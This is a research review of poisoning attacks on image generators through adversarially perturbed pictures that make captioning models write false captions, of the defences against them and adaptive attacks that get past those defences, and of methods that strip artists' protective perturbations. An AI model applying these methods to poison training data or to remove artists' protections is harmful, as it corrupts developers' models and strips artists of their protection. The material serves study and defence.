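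Training on better captions improves an image generator. Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, further trained two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same 10 million pictures, one with machine-written captions and the other with the pictures' alt text. Human raters judged that 48 percent of the pictures from the copy trained on machine-written captions followed the prompt, compared with 33 percent from the copy trained on alt text and 29 percent from the original model. Most of the gain therefore came from the captions and not from the extra training.

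Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, looked up how the developers of 13 generators released from 2022 to 2024 had captioned their pictures. They found no information on SDXL, Lumina-T2X or FLUX. Of the other ten, the eight released from DALL-E 3 (2023) onward were all trained with machine-written captions. The developers of six of these used a captioning model that anyone can download, while OpenAI and Google used their own.

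Developers of open models and datasets have continued this practice. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an open generator from Princeton and a training collection of 168 million pictures, all captioned with Qwen3-VL, a free model from Alibaba. Researchers captioned the 100 million pictures in *GPIC* (2026) with a smaller version of Qwen3-VL, using only about 1,500 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chip. The Chinese retailer JD also used Qwen3-VL for its generator JoyAI-Image, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). An attacker who can fool this one captioning model might therefore reach several generators. But many leading developers don't disclose their data, as Zeng and colleagues complain, so outsiders can't tell how widely they use the same captioning models.

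Machine captions fully prevent simple mislabelling from working only if the developer discards all the web captions, and some developers keep a share of them. OpenAI used the original caption 5 percent of the time when training DALL-E 3, to keep the model from picking up the captioning model's stylistic habits. At that rate, 1,000 mislabelled pictures would have roughly the effect of 50. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes choosing between the original and machine captions with equal probability, which would only halve the model's exposure to false captions.

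*Nucleus-Image* (2026) keeps a web caption if its CLIP-based alignment score is above 0.65 and replaces it if the score is below 0.30. For scores in between, it has the captioning model write a better caption from both the picture and the web caption, so that names and other details survive. A false caption that scored in this middle range might influence the new one, but a plain "dog" on a picture of a cat would probably score too low.

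Nightshade withstands machine captioning better than attacks that rely on false captions, because its pictures already have true ones. When Shan and colleagues recaptioned all their training pictures, the attack's success fell by less than 6 percent.

### How a perturbation produces a false caption

In a captioning model, an image encoder turns the picture into features, and a language model writes text based on those features. The language model never receives the pixels, so if the encoder gives a picture of a statue the features of a cat, the language model will write about a cat. Wu and colleagues exploit this weakness in an attack they call adversarial mislabelling.

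In their main example, the attacker wants a generator to draw statues when people ask for cats. "Cat" is the poisoned concept and "statue" the destination concept. The attacker takes a photograph of a statue and one of a cat, and a program looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \text{Dist}\big(\phi(x_{\text{statue}}+\delta),\; \phi(x_{\text{cat}})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < \epsilon$$

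Here $\phi$ is the image encoder of the captioning model, and Dist is the distance between two sets of features. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel. Wu and colleagues usually set it to 16/255, so no colour value may change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The program changes the pixels in small steps, as Nightshade does, until the features of the statue are close to those of the cat.

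The attacker posts the altered picture, which still looks like a statue. A developer copies it and runs the captioning model, which produces a caption about a cat. The attacker altered only the picture's features, but the developer's own software has now given it a false label. A generator trained on the picture and caption learns to connect the word "cat" with the look of statues.

A Nightshade picture has to fool the generator's image encoder, whereas a picture made for adversarial mislabelling only has to fool the captioning model. Once that model has written a false caption, the picture and caption should mislead almost any generator trained on them.

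This is an awkward way for an illustrator to protect her own work. If the captioning model calls her drawing of a dog a cat, she corrupts what the generator learns about the word "cat", but it still learns what her drawing looks like under the wrong name. A group of fantasy artists who wanted to corrupt the word "dragon" would have to post pictures of something else, altered so that the captioning model calls them dragons. Wu and colleagues still expect artists to find the method useful as a deterrent, and have announced a tool for them called Hemlock.

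### How well it worked

Wu and colleagues tested the open captioning models LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. They took pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and from Photo-Concept-Bucket, which contains many high-resolution photographs, and chose 25 pairs of concepts at random from the 100 most common in each. An attack on a picture succeeded if the caption mentioned the poisoned concept, left out the destination concept, and, in the example above, was rated by CLIP as a better match for the cat photograph than for the statue photograph.

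The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pictures, including 125 successfully mislabelled ones for each of the 25 poisoned concepts. Like Shan and colleagues, they measured the poisoning's success with a CLIP classifier. An unpoisoned model failed this test about 9 percent of the time. For comparison, they repeated the training with unaltered pictures that they had falsely captioned by hand. The table gives all rates in percent.

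| Pictures | Captioning model | Altered pictures miscaptioned | Poisoning success, altered pictures | Poisoning success, unaltered pictures with false captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetic | LLaVA | 73 | 92 | 88 |
| LAION-Aesthetic | BLIP-3 | 71 | 92 | 83 |
| LAION-Aesthetic | CogVLM | 72 | 88 | 87 |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | LLaVA | 89 | 90 | 86 |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | BLIP-3 | 93 | 98 | 92 |
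| Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 91 | 95 | 85 |

The captioning models were easier to fool on Photo-Concept-Bucket than on LAION, probably because detailed photographs leave more room to hide a perturbation than LAION's many images of single objects on white backgrounds. This matters for illustrators, whose work often has large plain areas. When the attack worked, the false captions fitted the photograph of the cat 90 to 97 percent as well as its own machine-written caption did. It made little difference whether the researchers asked for a short caption or the most detailed one possible.

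The same method worked on larger generators. With pictures from Photo-Concept-Bucket and captions from CogVLM, it succeeded 94 percent of the time on SDXL and 99 percent on FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture. Wu and colleagues conclude that altered pictures poison a model more effectively than unaltered ones with false captions, and suggest that the alteration forces the model to change more. Their evidence comes mostly from Stable Diffusion 2.1. On SDXL, altered and unaltered pictures did almost equally well (94 and 93 percent), and on FLUX the unaltered ones did slightly better (100 percent, compared with 99).

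Smaller doses worked too, at least on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Mislabelled pictures per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning success (percent) | 9 | 58 | 82 | 87 | 89 | 95 |

These numbers are less alarming given how much of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. At 125 pictures for each of 25 concepts, the set contained 3,125 false pairs, a quarter of the total, and an attacker is unlikely to control that share of a large web collection. At 25 pictures per concept, the total was 625, or 5 percent of a set of the same size, which is still a large share. Damage to the whole model may also have raised the success rates, since a blurred mess counts as a success. However, many of the poisoned pictures clearly showed the destination concept, so general damage can't explain all the successes.

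Training a model from scratch gives better evidence about pretraining. Wu and colleagues trained the Stable Diffusion 1.5 architecture on about 500,000 pictures from LAION-Aesthetic, with captions from LLaVA and 500 mislabelled pictures for each of 25 concepts. The poison made up about 2.5 percent of the data, and the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time. They did only one run, because training took ten days on one graphics card, and tested only one proportion of poison.

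In that run, the poisoned pictures for each concept made up 0.1 percent of the training set. The same share of the 700 million pictures used to train *Nucleus-Image* would be 700,000 pictures for one common word. A smaller share might have been enough, and a rare word would need far fewer pictures, but the experiment doesn't show how few. The attacker would have to post more pictures than the number needed, because some would fail to fool the captioning model.

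### Defences and ways around them

A developer can try to destroy the perturbation by compressing or blurring a copy of each picture and captioning the copy. The developer then pairs the caption with the original, so the generator's training pictures lose no quality. Wu and colleagues tested this defense with CogVLM on the four concept pairs that had been easiest to mislabel. They then tried an adaptive attack, which accounts for JPEG compression when computing the perturbation.

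| Treatment before captioning | Miscaptioned, basic attack | Miscaptioned, adaptive attack | Poisoning success, basic attack | Poisoning success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

JPEG compression stopped the basic attack completely but barely affected the adaptive one. The adaptive pictures also held up better against blur and noise, although the researchers had not designed them to withstand either.

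Filtering by CLIP similarity also worked against the basic attack but mostly failed against the adaptive one. A picture of a statue with a caption about a cat normally gets a low CLIP score, and a filter that discarded 5 percent of the clean pairs caught every false pair in the basic attack. The adaptive attack also raises the CLIP score between the altered picture and the false caption, and the filter then caught only 6 percent. Other filters did poorly even against the basic attack. When set to discard the same share of clean pairs, a filter for high training loss caught 45 percent of the poisoned pictures, one for poor image quality caught 6 percent, and one for poor captions caught 1 percent.

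Wu and colleagues assume that the adaptive attacker knows the developer's defences in full, including their settings. Real attackers may lack this knowledge, since an artist who posts a drawing today can't know which filter a company will use next year. But a later version of the attack, designed to work on unfamiliar captioning models, resisted the same defences without being fitted to them. After JPEG compression, 77 percent of its pictures were still miscaptioned, and the CLIP filter removed only 13 percent. This version was optimised against eight image encoders, four of them OpenAI's CLIP models, so a filter built on another kind of model might do better.

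Developers can also use several captioning models. For its generator SANA, Nvidia produced several captions for each picture and drew one at random for training, favoring those with higher CLIP scores. Wu and colleagues imitated this with their three models. When they always took the caption with the highest score, the adaptive attack fooled the system 99 percent of the time, because it had raised the false caption's score. When they chose as randomly as possible, the rate fell to 38 percent, close to the one in three expected if the perturbation fooled only one of the three models. The poisoning still succeeded 60 percent of the time.

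Disagreement between captioning models could be a better signal of poisoning. *MONET* (2026) is a dataset with captions from four models for its pictures, and a developer with such data could drop any picture that one model calls a cat and another calls a statue. This would catch perturbations that fool a single model, but fewer of those that fool several.

The most effective treatment that Wu and colleagues tried was diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. It reduced the adaptive attack's mislabelling rate to 1.7 percent. But it also blurred real detail, and captions of clean pictures became worse. Their average CLIP similarity to the original picture dropped from 0.31 to 0.24, and a developer using the usual cut-off of 0.2 would have had to discard more than a quarter of the training data. A generator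 trained on the remaining captions left out things named in the prompt, such as the birds when the prompt was for two birds by the sea.

Purification was also slow, taking 26 days for 50,000 pictures on one older graphics card, or about 45 seconds each. Captioning *GPIC* took about a twentieth of a second per picture, on a much faster chip. Wu and colleagues used a purifier made for ImageNet pictures with its default settings, so a developer could find a gentler and faster one.

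Developers could instead make a captioning model harder to fool by training its image encoder on altered pictures. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attackers could make LLaVA with its standard encoder produce a specific caption nearly every time. New training suppressed these attacks and kept the captions good. Some earlier hardened encoders had failed when attackers could change pixel values by up to 8/255 of their range. Wu and colleagues allowed twice that, so their attack would be a harder test. If the new encoders withstand it, developers would need to apply the defence only once, when they train the captioning model, rather than to every picture.

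### Captioning models the attacker cannot inspect

The basic attack requires a copy of the captioning model. Perturbations computed for one model fooled others less than 1 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore computed perturbations against eight open image encoders at once, hoping that images that misled all eight would also mislead an unfamiliar one. These images fooled BLIP-3 81 percent of the time and LLaVA 73 percent, but they fooled CogVLM, whose encoder differs more from the eight, only 19 percent of the time.

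They then tried the captioning services that Microsoft and Google sell to businesses. Microsoft's service miscaptioned 42 percent of the pictures and Google's 45 percent. These tests used the four pairs of concepts that had worked best before, so the rates might be lower for other pairs.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, a success rate of "over 73%" against commercial models, but that comes from a test using only pictures that had already fooled the services. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these pictures, and the poisoning succeeded 73 percent of the time with Google's captions and 82 percent with Microsoft's. The figure doesn't measure how many altered pictures would fool the services.

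An attacker can make the same selection cheaply, though. Wu and colleagues needed about five queries to check whether each picture worked. Finding 125 working pictures for one concept would take about 300 attempts and cost roughly one dollar at Microsoft's prices or two at Google's. But the developer has to use a service the attacker can query, and OpenAI's and Google's in-house captioning models may behave differently from anything on sale.

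Wu and colleagues told researchers at both companies about the weakness and sent them sample pictures. Microsoft acknowledged the report, then replied that it believed the work had no security impact. Its reply is easier to understand if you consider only the captioning service, because nobody has broken in or stolen data and a customer has only received a wrong description. The harm appears only if the customer trains a generator on many such descriptions.

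The paper also argues that adversarial mislabelling has an advantage over clean-label attacks such as Nightshade, because poison computed for one generator is likely to have little effect on another. This contradicts Shan and colleagues, who measured success rates of at least 72 percent when poison computed for one generator was used against another. The two papers share several authors, and the later one offers no experiment to support its claim, though it may still be right about newer generators. In the published results, Nightshade's perturbations transferred between generators much better than the basic mislabelling attack transferred between captioning models.

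### Captioning models in 2026

Newer vision-language models are still easy to fool. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations against five open encoders, with the same budget of 16/255. They matched details in parts of the picture as well as its overall features, and varied brightness and colour as they did so to keep the perturbation from depending on them. In August 2026 they asked each of five recent commercial models to describe 1,000 altered pictures. The attack succeeded 56 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna, 60 percent on GPT-5.6 Terra, 61 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, 76 percent on Claude Opus 5 and 81 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

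*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from another attack, tried on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their companies' ordinary websites. All three models described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Other cases were less clear. When a picture of a waterbird was altered to resemble scissors, the models' descriptions shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

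Because of such half-successes, the success rate depends on how success is defined. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the description of the altered picture with that of the picture it was meant to imitate, and counted a similarity of 0.5 or more as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which tests a different attack, also gives results for a threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, its attack succeeded only 4 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash and 12 percent on Claude Opus 4.6. A poisoner doesn't need a near-perfect match, since a caption about any cat will do, but the caption should also leave out the statue, and a similarity of 0.5 doesn't guarantee this. The rate that matters for poisoning probably lies between the rates at the two thresholds.

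JPEG compression is less useful against these newer attacks than it was against the basic one. In a smaller test on six slightly older commercial models, it lowered the average success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack from 86 to 80 percent. The best of the six defences they tried, a learned purifier called DISCO, lowered the rate to 59 percent.

The results on open models may matter more for poisoning, because developers use these models to caption their training pictures. Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 82 percent of the time on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the model family that Alibaba used to caption pictures for its generator Qwen-Image. They did not test Qwen3-VL, the captioning model for *i1* and *GPIC*. But anyone can download it and compute perturbations directly against its encoder, which ought to be easier than attacking a model without access to its weights.

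None of this follow-up work trained a generator on the false captions, so it remains untested whether fooling a 2026 captioning model would poison a 2026 generator. Routine image processing could also weaken the attack. Jia and colleagues started with pictures of only 224 by 224 pixels. Zeng and colleagues crop each picture to a square and, if it is larger than 512 by 512 pixels, shrink it to that size before captioning it. A perturbation spread over a large illustration may not survive this unless the artist has allowed for it.

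Timing also favours the developer. An artist has to choose a perturbation when she posts her picture, and she can't change the copies that others have already made. The developer can caption those copies again whenever a better model appears. At the speed reported for *GPIC*, captioning a billion pictures again would take about 15,000 hours on a single H100, or less than a day on a thousand.

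## Can protective perturbations be removed?

Many artists worry about people using image generators to copy their style, and some fear that the copies will take away their customers. In this practice, called style mimicry, a forger fine-tunes a generator on one artist's pictures and then asks it for new pictures that look like hers. Several free tools add a perturbation to an artwork to disrupt the fine-tuning. Researchers have found ways to undo much of this protection for most of the tools they have tested, although some artworks keep more of it than others.

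### How the tools work

Glaze comes from the University of Chicago group that later built Nightshade. According to Martin and colleagues, the program compares the artist's style with those of artists whose work is in the public domain and picks one that is different from hers, but not so different that the changes would be obvious. It redraws her picture in that style, keeping the composition, and then perturbs the original until its features resemble those of the redrawn version. A generator fine-tuned on the altered picture should learn a style closer to the one Glaze picked.

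*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of method an encoder attack. Nightshade uses the same kind of calculation, but its target is a picture of a different concept. Mist, another popular tool, also shifts the latent towards a different picture, but Martin and colleagues describe it mainly as an attack on the denoising process.

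Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser, the network that predicts the noise in a latent. Its developers wanted to stop people from making fake pictures of someone from a few photographs, but it also works against style mimicry. The program looks for the perturbation that makes the noise predictions as bad as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, t) - \epsilon\rVert_2^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \kappa$$

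The noisy latent $z'_t$ comes from the altered picture, and the perturbation $\delta$ must stay within the size limit $\kappa$. The perturbation raises the error that fine-tuning minimises, so the generator tends to learn the perturbation and learns less of the artwork.

Styborski and colleagues studied how this happens in textual inversion, a light form of fine-tuning that changes only the vector for one new word. They replaced that vector with random ones and measured how much the noise prediction changed in each part of the picture. A word learned from clean pictures mainly affected the object it was supposed to name, but the influence of a word learned from altered pictures spread far into the background.

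The perturbations had most of their effect when the latent contained a low to moderate amount of noise. If there is almost none, the network can't determine what noise was added, and its best prediction is zero whatever the word. If there is almost nothing but noise, the network can return its input. Most learning therefore happens between these extremes, and a perturbation computed from the same error has most of its effect there too. When the researchers compressed the pictures, then avoided those noise levels and ignored the background during training, the results were about as good as with clean pictures for six kinds of perturbation. The explanation fits Anti-DreamBooth better than Glaze, because Glaze attacks the encoder, which doesn't use noise levels.

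Protecting a style is easier in one way than corrupting a base model, because an artist can alter all of her own pictures and doesn't need thousands of other people to take part. It is harder in another, because a forger who targets her can look at the results and try another removal method if they are poor, while a company with a billion pictures can't give hers that much attention.

### A test with ten artists

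In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. They assumed that every picture a forger could find was protected. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures and generated new pictures from ten prompts, such as an astronaut riding a horse.

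Researchers tried four methods of purification, which means processing a picture to remove its perturbation before training on it. The simplest adds random noise to drown out the perturbation. DiffPure adds noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. Noisy upscaling also adds noise, but cleans the picture with a model made for enlarging images, which has learned to handle noisy ones.

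The fourth method, IMPRESS++, builds on IMPRESS, a 2023 method designed specifically to remove protection from artworks. A protected picture tends to change noticeably when a generator's encoder compresses it and the decoder restores it. IMPRESS searches for a picture that looks like the protected one but changes less in this process. The Glaze team had criticised the evaluation of IMPRESS for relying on automated scores and said that the method did poorly on artists whose styles the generator hadn't already learned.

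Hönig and colleagues therefore used human judges, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each judge compared two generated pictures, one from a model trained on protected art and the other from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Some judges chose the better-looking picture, and others the one closer to the artist's style. With ten prompts and five judges for each comparison, the forger's success rate for an artist was

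$$\frac{1}{10 \cdot 5}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{\text{judges}} \mathbb{1}[\text{picture from protected art preferred}]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is one if the judge preferred that picture and zero otherwise. A rate of 50 percent means no protection remains, because the judges prefer each picture equally often. A rate near zero means the protection works.

Noisy upscaling did best, with a median success rate above 40 percent against each of the three protection tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2 percent) and contemporary ones (43.5 percent), so the Glaze team's objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply to noisy upscaling. IMPRESS++ was more complicated than the other methods but had no clear advantage.

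Glaze often failed even when the researchers made no attempt to remove it. Judges preferred the copy made from Glazed art to the one made from unprotected art 30 percent of the time, whereas Hönig and colleagues calculate from Glaze's original evaluation that the figure should have been at most 10 percent. They attribute the gap to small differences in fine-tuning software, so a forger could get around part of the protection by accident, just by using a different program from the one the Glaze team tested. Glaze still gave some protection, since the judges preferred the copy from unprotected art the other 70 percent of the time.

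The paper concludes that forgers can easily bypass all the protections and that the best results are, on average, indistinguishable from copies of unprotected art. This slightly overstates how well any single method works. A success rate slightly above 40 percent means that judges still prefer the copy of unprotected art almost three times out of five. When the researchers picked the best of the four methods for each picture, the forger did at least as well as with unprotected art, but this compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt. A real forger can also make several attempts, but could do the same with unprotected art.

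The best-protected artist was much safer than the median one, but apparent protection often arose because Stable Diffusion copied a style badly even without perturbations. Hönig and colleagues examined cases in which all five judges had rejected the picture made from protected art in favor of one made from unprotected art. In many of these cases, the traces of the perturbation were gone, and neither picture looked much like the artist's work.

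Each artist's rate on each question is also based on only 50 judgements, so chance could easily move it by seven percentage points. The judges probably included few artists. The researchers tried to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to help with a study that would show the tools' limits. An illustrator might notice differences that these judges missed, though the judges may be more like the people who buy pictures.

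### The disadvantage of publishing first

Hönig and colleagues argue that better protection tools won't solve the problem, because the artist has to act first, just as she does against a captioning model. A forger can save her picture and wait for a removal method that works. Even if she later replaces it with a better-protected version, the old one may still be in an internet archive. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) had already called it "a nearly impossible requirement" for a protected picture to withstand every present and future removal method.

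New versions of Glaze and Mist came out after Hönig and colleagues had finished their study, and the same removal methods worked on those too. The researchers worry that a weak tool can leave an artist worse off than no tool if she posts work she would otherwise have kept offline.

The Glaze team replied that the more of the perturbation noisy upscaling removes, the more of the artist's detail it destroys, because it replaces many of the picture's pixels with ones generated by a model. The team found that the damage was worst for faces, textured work and high-contrast work, while smooth, flat styles such as anime and cartoons were easier to clean. It also released Glaze 2.1, which it had adjusted to resist noisy upscaling.

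The evidence on loss of detail is mixed. The team first tested its own version of noisy upscaling, and later acknowledged that the original researchers' code produced better-looking pictures. Judges in the study by Hönig and colleagues rated quality separately from style, and the results were similar for both, so any lost detail didn't bother them much. But some kinds of art could have lost a lot of detail without it showing in the averages. Martin and colleagues describe textured work as harder to purify, because the texture hides the perturbation.

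The case for version 2.1 is harder to judge. The team showed sample pictures rather than a study with human raters and said that the effect varied considerably between styles and artists.

The two sides disagree most about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and says that artists will update the tool and treat their pictures again. The comparison holds only for new pictures, because updating a virus scanner protects the same computer, while updating Glaze can't protect copies that forgers have already saved. Updates therefore help an illustrator who has just started posting her work more than one with a large portfolio online, whose older pictures may already be enough for a forger.

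A weak tool could also help by deterring people who don't want to bother removing the protection. Hönig and colleagues would answer that their removal methods take little effort or skill. But neither side measured how many forgers try to remove protection, or whether artists post more because they trust the tools, so it is hard to say whether Glaze does more good than harm. An artist who would post her work anyway risks little more than a slightly blemished picture by using Glaze, but someone who posts only because she thinks it keeps her safe risks more.

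### Finding and subtracting the perturbation

Noisy upscaling treats every picture the same way, whether or not it is perturbed. *LightShed*, from researchers in Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio, uses a model trained to recognize the perturbations. Because anyone can download the protection tools, the researchers could make as many protected pictures as they needed and compare them with the originals.

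They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. Here the output is an estimate of the perturbation, with the content of the picture left out. The program then calculates the entropy of this estimate, a measure of how varied its values are. If the entropy passes a threshold, the program flags the picture as protected and subtracts the estimate from it:

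$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat{\delta}$$

LightShed detected nearly all of the pictures altered with Nightshade and flagged no clean pictures in the test. One LightShed model can also recognise pictures altered with several tools, including Glaze.

Martin and colleagues found that using two tools on the same picture made the perturbation easier to detect. They also found regular patterns in both tools' perturbations. These run mostly in the same directions as the picture's strong patterns, such as the lines and edges of a drawing, which makes them harder for viewers to see. A less regular perturbation might be harder to detect, but it might also be more visible.

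Detecting perturbations doesn't help a forger, who needs a particular artist's pictures and so has to remove the perturbations from them. A company collecting a billion pictures can drop the ones it detects. Artists who use Nightshade to punish scraping would consider this a failure, because the generator is unharmed, but an artist who only wanted to keep her work out of the training data would succeed. If the company instead removes the perturbations and trains on the pictures, the generator is still unharmed and her work is in the training data.

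The University of Cambridge reported in June 2025 that people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total. LightShed's developers said they built it to encourage better protection, and their project page offers the code only on request and for research.

LightShed seems to be better at finding perturbations than at removing them, at least with Mist. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) protected pictures of cats with Mist, cleaned them with LightShed, and trained a generator on the cleaned pictures. In more than 85 percent of side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the output of a generator trained on unprotected photographs. The test was small, with 15 participants and only pictures of cats, but it suggests that a program's detection rate is a poor guide to how well it restores pictures.

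LightShed also has to be trained on examples of each new kind of perturbation. It might miss a new tool's perturbations for a while, but once the tool is public, anyone can use it to produce the examples.

### Ordinary image models as removal tools

Pleimling and colleagues mainly tested whether removing protective perturbations still requires special methods. They gave protected pictures to general image-to-image models, which redraw a picture according to a written instruction. These models have learned what pictures normally look like from huge numbers of clean ones, so they tend to leave out the perturbation when they redraw a picture. This weakened all six protection schemes tested, including watermarks and tools against face manipulation, and newer, larger models generally weakened them more than older ones did.

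Their main test of style used 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the paintings and used CLIP to classify the style of the generated pictures. CLIP ranked Van Gogh among the top three styles for 1 percent of the pictures without any removal, 48 percent after removal with INSIGHT, a specialised method, and 75 percent after removal with FLUX, an ordinary image model. Even with FLUX, CLIP ranked Van Gogh first for only 4 percent of the pictures. He is also one of the most famous painters, so Stable Diffusion had already learned a lot about his style before the fine-tuning.

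In the study with cats, people said the results from OpenAI's GPT-4o image model fitted the description of a cat better than those from unprotected photographs more than 80 percent of the time. GPT-4o redraws pictures quite freely and often improves them. That helps when the goal is a good picture of a cat, but it may smooth away the brushwork that a forger wants to copy, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o would be good at stealing a style.

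The researchers also tried to make perturbations that would survive removal by including the removal step in the calculation. With a tool that protects faces, only about three of 17 pictures (17 percent) kept their protection. With a scheme that marks pictures so that their owner can trace them, the new perturbations failed completely. In both cases, the calculation stopped making progress early. That may be a problem with this way of computing perturbations, so robust ones could still exist, but none of these studies found one.

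### Which artworks stay protected

Hönig and colleagues complained that artists cannot check how well a tool protects them. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) offer a way to do so. They protected 300 artworks with six methods at nine strengths each, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one artwork at a time, and gave each result a protection score. The score is zero if the generator copies the artwork as well after training on the protected version as it does after training on the original, and one if it copies no better than a generator that has never seen the artwork.

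The scores varied widely between artworks, even with the same method at the same strength. This variation was 1.6 to 1.9 times as large as the variation between repeated training runs, so chance differences between runs can't explain all of it. A work that was hard to protect with one method was usually hard to protect with the others.

The program PATINA predicts how well a perturbation will protect an artwork. It applies a short trial perturbation, measures how several ready-made models respond, and estimates the protection score for all 54 combinations of method and strength. It then recommends the weakest perturbation that should be good enough, or warns the artist that none will be. This takes about a quarter of the computing of one fine-tuning run.

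The researchers counted a work as protected if about half of the forger's pictures would lose the style or be too distorted to use. When every artwork got the same treatment, 18 percent fell short by CSD, a common measure of style. With PATINA's recommendations, only 4 percent did, and the perturbations were no more visible on average. The gain was largest for the quarter of works hardest to protect, where the share that fell short dropped from 48 to 3 percent.

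These figures apply when the forger doesn't try to remove the perturbations. Kang and colleagues also tested noisy upscaling on works with the strongest perturbation in the study, which could change each colour value by up to 18 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the percentage of works that still counted as protected by two measures of style (CSD and ArtSim) and one of image quality (CLIP-IQA).

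| Artworks after noisy upscaling | CSD | ArtSim | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All works, best single method | 54 | 47 | 55 |
| Works without a warning from PATINA | 74 | 69 | 63 |
| Works with a warning from PATINA | 33 | 31 | 41 |

Kang and colleagues found that about half of the works kept a useful amount of protection, which seems better for artists than what Hönig and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues used other protection methods, gave their forger only one picture to train on, and relied on automated scores, which both Hönig and colleagues and the Glaze team distrust. Even if half of a forger's pictures are spoiled, the forger can generate a hundred and keep the good ones.

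PATINA is probably most useful for its warnings. An artist who learns that a drawing will be easy to copy can post a smaller version or keep it offline. However, PATINA was trained on examples of noisy upscaling, and it can't predict the effect of removal methods invented later. The researchers also leave open whether works that are hard to protect against Stable Diffusion are also hard to protect against newer generators such as FLUX and Qwen-Image.

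### Copying without training

Some forgers can now give an image editor a picture and ask for a new one based on it, without training a model. Glaze and similar tools may do little to prevent this, and one study suggests they can even help the forger.

In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures. They used two automated scores to measure how well the results matched the editing instructions. For 54 to 68 percent of ordinary photographs protected with PhotoGuard, a tool against unwanted editing, the protected version matched at least as well as the unprotected one. The figure was 68 to 78 percent when the instruction was to change a photograph into a style such as cubism, and 54 to 57 percent for artworks protected with Glaze or Mist.

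The researchers suggest that the editor treats the perturbation as noise and replaces it with new content that follows the instruction. This may be right, but the scores don't show that the forger is better off. A forger usually wants to keep something of the artist's picture, so if protection leads to an edit that fits the instruction better but keeps less of the original, it has partly worked. The figures for Glaze and Mist are also close to 50 percent, which is what you would expect if the perturbation made no difference. It's safer to conclude that these tools did little to stop this kind of editing than that they made it easier.

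A perturbation can also disappear because the forger uses a different model from the one it was made for. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that this failure is worse for a picture's owner than for someone attacking a classifier. A failed attack on a classifier leaves the picture unchanged, but an image generator that the perturbation doesn't disrupt can redraw the picture without it, giving the forger a clean copy to use with any other model.

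One purifier uses a newer type of model than the perturbations targeted. In tests with six protection methods and 2,100 editing tasks, it brought the edited pictures 3 to 6 decibels closer to edits of the unprotected originals, which means the average squared difference fell by a half to three quarters. The purifier was trained on public pictures, none of them protected.

Newer editors such as FLUX.2 are a harder problem for artists, because they can take a person or object from one picture and put it into a completely new scene. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, designed a perturbation for them. When such an editor works, each part of the new picture uses attention to find the matching parts of the original. VETO makes this attention as spread out as possible, by maximising

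$$H(A) = -\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that part $i$ of one picture gives to part $j$ of the other. The program adds up this quantity for both directions, from the new picture to the original and back. If attention is spread over the whole original, the editor can't pick out the details it needs.

VETO lowered FLUX.2's success rate on 300 editing tasks from 81 percent to 3 percent, using a much fainter perturbation than older methods do. It worked nearly as well on several variants of the same editor. But the artist needs a copy of the editor to compute the perturbation, and the researchers didn't test VETO against closed services such as OpenAI's.

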